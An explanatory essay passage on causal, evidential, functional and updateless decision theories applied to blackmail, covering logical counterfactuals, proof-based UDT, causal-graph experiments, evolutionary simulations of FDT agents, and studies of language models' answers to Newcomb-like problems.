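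MacAskill proposes a similar compromise from the causal side. He distinguishes a criterion of rightness, which says what makes an act right, from a decision procedure, which is a method for choosing. In chess, for example, checkmate determines who wins, but players choose moves by rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early. MacAskill reads Yudkowsky and Soares as mostly asking which decision procedure works best, whereas CDT and EDT are criteria of rightness. He would apply CDT to everything, including acts, rules and kinds of character. CDT can then imply that a person should become someone who refuses blackmail, even though refusing is the wrong act once she has received the letter.

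The best procedure would then depend on the facts. If MacAskill's daughter might carry a gene that causes cancer, he would hope she followed EDT. He adds that nobody could constantly do the calculations that any of these theories requires, so the best procedure for a human being is a set of rough rules.

If both sides accepted the truce, they would settle much of their quarrel over the word "rational", but they would still disagree about Carl, who already has the letter and never committed himself to anything. A commitment made now would come too late to affect the prediction, so CDT gives him no reason to make one. Under FDT, he should refuse anyway if the blackmailer's prediction depended on Carl's reasoning. The commitment theory supports the same choice only if it treats people as bound by commitments they would have made but didn't.

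Gauthier and Parfit would also disagree about whether a person can commit herself just by deciding to. Gauthier thought that nobody can sincerely intend an act that she expects to have sufficient reason not to do. If so, a victim who believes that paying will be rational can't simply resolve to refuse. Parfit thinks such an intention is sometimes possible, but that forming it may take drugs or hypnosis. He thinks it might be easier for someone who could persuade herself that refusing was rational. Accepting a theory on which refusal is irrational may therefore make it harder to become someone who refuses.

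The two sides would also have to settle what the general commitment covers, since the value of committing to refuse depends on which blackmailers one expects. Judging characters and rules by CDT would not always produce the same commitments as UDT. Suppose Omega bases a counterfactual mugging on a digit of pi that the agent already knows. Under CDT she has nothing to gain by becoming a person who pays, but under UDT she should pay if that was the best policy given her beliefs before she knew the digit. Applying UDT therefore requires deciding how far back those beliefs should go.

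Finally, a blackmailer may misjudge a victim who has committed to refusing, and threaten her anyway. If she finds that she could still break her commitment, Parfit would tell her to do so, just as he would tell the man on the island to hand over the coconut. A defender of FDT would tell her to keep it, because a commitment that people abandon once they are threatened would never have protected anyone.

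## Can these theories be made precise, and have they been tested?

Under FDT, a victim who has received the letter compares what would happen if her decision function output "pay" for this input with what would happen if it output "refuse". But the function has only one output for each input. If that output is "refuse", then to evaluate paying she has to suppose something logically impossible, like 7 being even. She then has to work out what else would be different, and in particular whether the blackmailer would have foreseen that she would pay. Soares and Fallenstein call this a logical counterfactual, and nobody has a satisfactory theory of it.

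Carl, who follows CDT, has an easier task. He only has to imagine his body moving differently, which contradicts no law of logic, and he can use Pearl's methods to learn about causes from observation and experiment. But CDT isn't fully specified either. A machine's "act" is the work of many transistors, and it isn't obvious how to represent them all by a single node in a causal graph. Soares and Fallenstein mention a machine that might overheat if it chose an act that needed a lot of computation. A graph with one node for the act could easily leave out the overheating.

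Yudkowsky and Soares would have liked to give FDT an operator called "true", which would revise the agent's beliefs to fit a scenario where any given logical sentence holds. The agent could use it, for example, to work out how likely the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false. They don't know how to define such an operator, so FDT's equation requires a finished graph of what depends on what, and applies Pearl's "do" operator to that graph. They say that working out the graph from observation and experiment is perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT.

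The same problem arises if the agent asks what would happen if she used a different decision function. She could go through a list of functions and imitate the one with the best results. But the predictor has studied the function she really uses, which is the one that goes through the list. To evaluate each alternative, she would have to imagine the predictor responding as though her actual function behaved like that alternative.

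Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be false, and an FDT agent only needs to answer narrow questions, such as how this predictor's forecast would change if her output did. People can often tell when someone is predicting them. These points are more reassuring about perfect predictors, for whom everyone would draw much the same graph, than about a blackmailer who knows his victim only roughly.

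### One blackmailer, two graphs

Suppose a man considers blackmailing his acquaintances. He demands $20,000, and a refusal always leads to $100,000 of damage. He threatens 90% of the people who would pay and 10% of those who would refuse. So far, all the timid people he has considered would have paid and all the bold ones would have refused. A timid woman has received a letter from him and is deciding whether to pay.

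She can draw two graphs that fit these facts equally well. In the first, he imagines himself in her place and works out what she would conclude, so an arrow runs from the output of her decision function to his forecast. In the second, he only notices that she is timid, so an arrow runs to his forecast from her timidity but not from her output.

| | Average cost of paying | Average cost of refusing | Advice |
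|---|---|---|---|
| He works through her reasoning | 0.9 × $20,000 = $18,000 | 0.1 × $100,000 = $10,000 | Refuse |
| He judges by her timidity | 0.9 × $20,000 = $18,000 | 0.9 × $100,000 = $90,000 | Pay |

He probably does some of both, working through her reasoning in a fraction *w* of cases and going by her timidity in the rest. His chance of threatening her if she would refuse is then 0.9 − 0.8*w*, and refusing is the better policy only if *w* is above 0.9. He may not know the value of *w*, and his past letters provide no evidence of it, because timidity and paying have always gone together.

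Carl pays whichever graph is right, because the forecast comes before his act in both. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Soares note that Carl can use the same graph for Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion if he relabels the nodes, but Fiona, who follows FDT, needs two different graphs. The descriptions of those problems make clear which graph is right, whereas a real blackmail victim has to find out for herself.

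### Finding the algorithm in the world

Soares and Fallenstein describe two attempts to make UDT precise. The first, graphical UDT, uses a graph that shows both physical causes and logical connections, with one node for the agent's algorithm. The agent then applies FDT's equation, but sets the node to a whole policy instead of a single output.

Drawing the graph is the hard part, because an accurate description of the world might be a list of molecules, and the agent would have to recognise which of them are running her algorithm. A copy of the algorithm might be in an unfamiliar programming language, or someone might have disguised it on purpose.

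Finding every exact copy of the agent's algorithm still wouldn't be enough. Suppose an opponent in a prisoner's dilemma does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. The graph should make his move depend on both her algorithm and a source of randomness, which is easy to draw once one knows his rule. But other people's decisions may be related to her algorithm without referring to it, for example because they have an imperfect model of how she will behave. Most human blackmailers' decisions would be of this kind. Soares and Fallenstein say that a satisfactory version of graphical UDT would have to cover these cases too, and that this seems difficult in general.

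### Searching for proofs

The second attempt, proof-based UDT, does without the graph. It treats the whole environment as a program that computes an outcome, and looks for proofs about that program in formal arithmetic, as in the simplified Retro Blackmail case. The procedure needs a description of the environment, a description of the agent's algorithm, a list of policies and a list of outcomes in order of preference:

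```
for each outcome, from best to worst:
    for each policy:
        if arithmetic proves "if the agent's algorithm outputs
        this policy, this outcome results":
            return this policy
return the first policy on the list
```

A proof about the outcome will cover any copy of the agent that the blackmailer is running, however well he has hidden it, so nobody has to locate the copies in advance.

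No computer could carry out the full procedure, because that requires knowing whether a proof exists, and a search for one might never end. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want to define the best policy, not write a practical program. But the definition gives wrong answers in some cases.

One problem is that the procedure needs certainty. In mechanical blackmail, if the blackmailer wrongly threatens a random 0.09% of refusers, refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000. The procedure first looks for a proof that some action leads to no loss. It finds none, because refusing sometimes leads to a loss and paying always does. It then moves on to the next outcome, a loss of $1,000, and finds a proof that paying leads to it. It therefore returns "pay", although refusing costs less on average.

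A worse problem is that some proofs are spurious. In logic, a statement of the form "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, whatever B is. Suppose the agent's algorithm is a single line that always outputs "refuse". One can prove in arithmetic that it never outputs "pay", and therefore that if it outputs "pay", the agent loses nothing. If the procedure checks "pay" first, it finds this proof and returns "pay" as the best policy. In Retro Blackmail, an agent that paid would actually lose $100 million, while one that refused would lose nothing.

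The procedure doesn't make this mistake when the algorithm it evaluates is the procedure itself. Suppose arithmetic could prove that the procedure never returns a certain policy. The procedure would then find a spurious proof that this policy leads to the best outcome, and would return the policy, contradicting the first proof. So if arithmetic is consistent, spurious proofs can't cause this mistake. Soares and Fallenstein credit this result to Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, but they aren't satisfied, because they also want to know what it means to ask what a simpler algorithm "would" have done. They wonder whether a rock with "Low" written on it should count as an agent that could have chosen "High".

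Even when the proofs are sound, a powerful predictor can lose to a weaker one. In a game from the LessWrong contributor Vladimir Slepnev, a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote, and otherwise both get nothing. The human has heard that UDT agents are very good at predicting people, so he writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1. The human is in the same position as the baron in the earlier blackmail game, and he doesn't need to know much about how the agent works.

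To handle chance, one could replace proofs with probabilities and calculate the expected utility given that the algorithm outputs "pay". But if the agent is certain that the algorithm outputs "refuse", then "pay" has probability zero and its expected utility is undefined, as it is under EDT. In 2015, Soares and Fallenstein thought that a better theory of uncertainty about logic might help, but weren't sure that a satisfactory account of logical counterfactuals exists.

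### Blackmail as a mechanised causal graph

MacDermott and colleagues use mechanised causal graphs to locate this problem more precisely, though they don't solve it. These graphs have one layer for ordinary events, such as a letter or a payment, and another for the events' "mechanisms". An event's mechanism is a node that determines how the event responds to its causes. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule, such as "refuse if a letter comes".

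They use transparent Newcomb as an example, and mechanical blackmail has the same form:

```
decision rule       ->  blackmailer's plan
blackmailer's plan  ->  letter
decision rule       ->  act
letter              ->  act     (she reads it before she acts)
letter              ->  loss
act                 ->  loss
```

The blackmailer's plan depends on the victim's rule, not on her act. The letter influences her act, so if the plan depended on the act, the graph would contain a loop, which graphs of this kind can't have.

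Unlike a CDT agent, an FDT agent here chooses a rule instead of an act and doesn't condition on the letter. The table separates these two changes for the blackmailer who wrongly threatens 0.09% of refusers, where *p* is the probability that a letter comes.

| | She conditions on the letter | She doesn't condition on the letter |
|---|---|---|
| She chooses an act | Pay: −$1,000. Refuse: −$1,000,000 | Pay: −*p* × $1,000. Refuse: −*p* × $1,000,000 |
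| She chooses a rule | Pay: −$1,000. Refuse: −$1,000,000 | Pay: −$1,000. Refuse: −$900 |

Refusing is better only in the bottom right-hand cell. If she chooses a rule but takes the letter as given, the rule can no longer affect whether the letter comes. If she reasons as if she hadn't seen the letter but chooses only an act, *p* stays the same because her act doesn't affect whether the letter comes. MacDermott and colleagues note that, in general, acting as one would have precommitted to act requires both changes. They therefore prefer the name "updatelessness" to "policy selection", which describes only one of them.

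The case for refusing now depends on the arrow from the victim's rule to the blackmailer's plan. If that arrow represents an ordinary physical cause, one could test for it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest assigning decision rules to agents at random and observing the results. In the case of the man who blackmails his acquaintances, an experimenter could randomly choose half of a group of timid people and train them to refuse, without making them seem bolder. If he then threatened only 10% of the trained group, the first graph would be right, and if he still threatened 90%, the second would be.

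The experiment wouldn't work for Retro Blackmail, where the researcher relies on the agent's original code. A rule assigned to the agent today can't change that code, so the trial would find no effect. But a defender of FDT believes that the original code's behaviour depends on the same algorithm. MacDermott and colleagues call this FDT's epistemic problem. FDT agents need to know what would happen if a logical fact were different, and nobody can yet say how they could find out, even in principle.

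MacDermott and colleagues suggest updateless EDT as a substitute. Its followers choose the rule they would be happiest to learn they had, so they need only observed correlations. MacDermott and colleagues think this would probably be adequate, because it seems to disagree with FDT only in problems that philosophers doubt are well-defined, such as the smoking lesion. However, correlations can also be hard to obtain. The timid woman would need to know how often the blackmailer threatens timid people who would refuse, and so far there have been no such people.

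Researchers are still using causal models to study Newcomb's problem, for example in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026).

### Simulated evolution

Another way to test a decision theory is to assume that its followers have the right graph and see how well they do. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, ran computer simulations in which agents play a game many times. In each generation, 1% of the agents copy themselves, 1% die, and another 0.1% change type at random. High earners are more likely to be chosen to reproduce, and low earners to die.

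The first game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets 1. The population of 10,000 starts with equal numbers of FDT agents, simple cooperators and CDT agents, who always defect. Before playing, each agent receives a signal of the opponent's type that is right 90% of the time. FDT agents cooperate if the signal indicates another FDT agent and defect otherwise. In the first generation, the expected average payoff per game is 6.8 for FDT agents, 6.1 for CDT agents and 3.1 for cooperators.

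FDT agents came to dominate the population even when most agents followed CDT at the start, though this took longer and depended on the random changes of type. When the signal was right 60% of the time or less, FDT agents always defected and did no better than CDT agents. They began to win when it was right around 65% of the time.

In the second game, transparent Newcomb, the large prize is 10,000, the small one is 1,000 and the predictor is right 99% of the time. FDT agents average 9,910 and CDT agents 1,100, so FDT agents took over quickly. Topper then ran the game six times with random prizes and a random accuracy between 50% and 100%. FDT agents quickly dominated in three of the runs. The lowest predictor accuracy among those three was 68.9%.

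The third game is a version of the Keynesian beauty contest, in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and tries to guess two-thirds of the average. The players are CDT agents, FDT agents and agents who guess at random. FDT agents assume that all other FDT agents will make the same guess as they do, while CDT agents leave other CDT agents out of their estimates. With equal numbers of each type, CDT agents guess 23.68 and FDT agents guess 21.05, which is the correct answer. The population settled at about 78% FDT agents and 22% CDT agents, because both types guess 0 once the random guessers have gone. Topper admits that his model of CDT agents in this game is rather shallow.

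None of these games involves threats. Transparent Newcomb is the closest to blackmail, but an FDT agent that the predictor misjudges only takes the smaller prize, so the game leaves out the large losses that critics of FDT care about most.

The simulations also don't solve the problem of the missing graph. Topper tells his FDT agents how accurate the signals and predictors are, and programs them to assume, correctly, that other FDT agents will decide as they do. He calls constructing such graphs from data the main open problem in the field.

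Topper hoped that watching FDT agents spread would help settle what it means to be rational. The results support the claim that agents with FDT's dispositions prosper on average when others can detect those dispositions. But Schwarz and Parfit already accept that people can benefit from having a disposition that leads to foolish acts. Since strategies in an evolutionary simulation spread according to their average payoff, the simulation can't show whether someone who already has the letter should care about that average.

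A simulation of blackmail would still be useful if the blackmailers evolved too. With a fixed population of blackmailers, we can work out the winner from the refusal condition without a simulation. If blackmailers could change, some might start threatening everyone, and the simulation could show whether refusers drive them out or learn to pay.

### What language models answer

Researchers have also begun to give language models decision problems. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) measures how similar two models are by the share of multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems on which they choose the same answer. Two models that answered at random would agree about 34.1% of the time.

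The paper labels each question "attitude" or "capability". In one attitude question, two exact copies of an agent play a prisoner's dilemma, and the model must say whether to cooperate or defect. CDT and FDT give different answers, so the model's choice suggests which theory it favours. In a capability question, Alice is about to play transparent Newcomb, and the model must say whether she should buy and wear a sleep mask. The mask would serve the same purpose as the blindfold that an evidential agent would pay for. A third example asks whether waking up late causes heart attacks if a gene causes both.

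None of these three examples involves blackmail. The similarity score also can't justify the arrow that FDT needs. Two models might agree on most questions because they learned from the same texts, and that agreement wouldn't show that one model's choice depends on the output of the other's reasoning.

A model's answers to such questions are also weak evidence of how it would behave. Choosing "cooperate" from a list has no consequences for the model, and it may be repeating an argument from its training data. To learn how a model would respond to blackmail, researchers would have to give it something to lose in a task and then have someone threaten it.

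Such a test would need more than one kind of blackmailer, because a model that had merely learned the rule "never give in to blackmail" would refuse a perfect predictor just as an FDT agent does. If a blackmailer threatened everyone and demanded less than the damage, FDT and CDT agents would both pay, but the model would still refuse.
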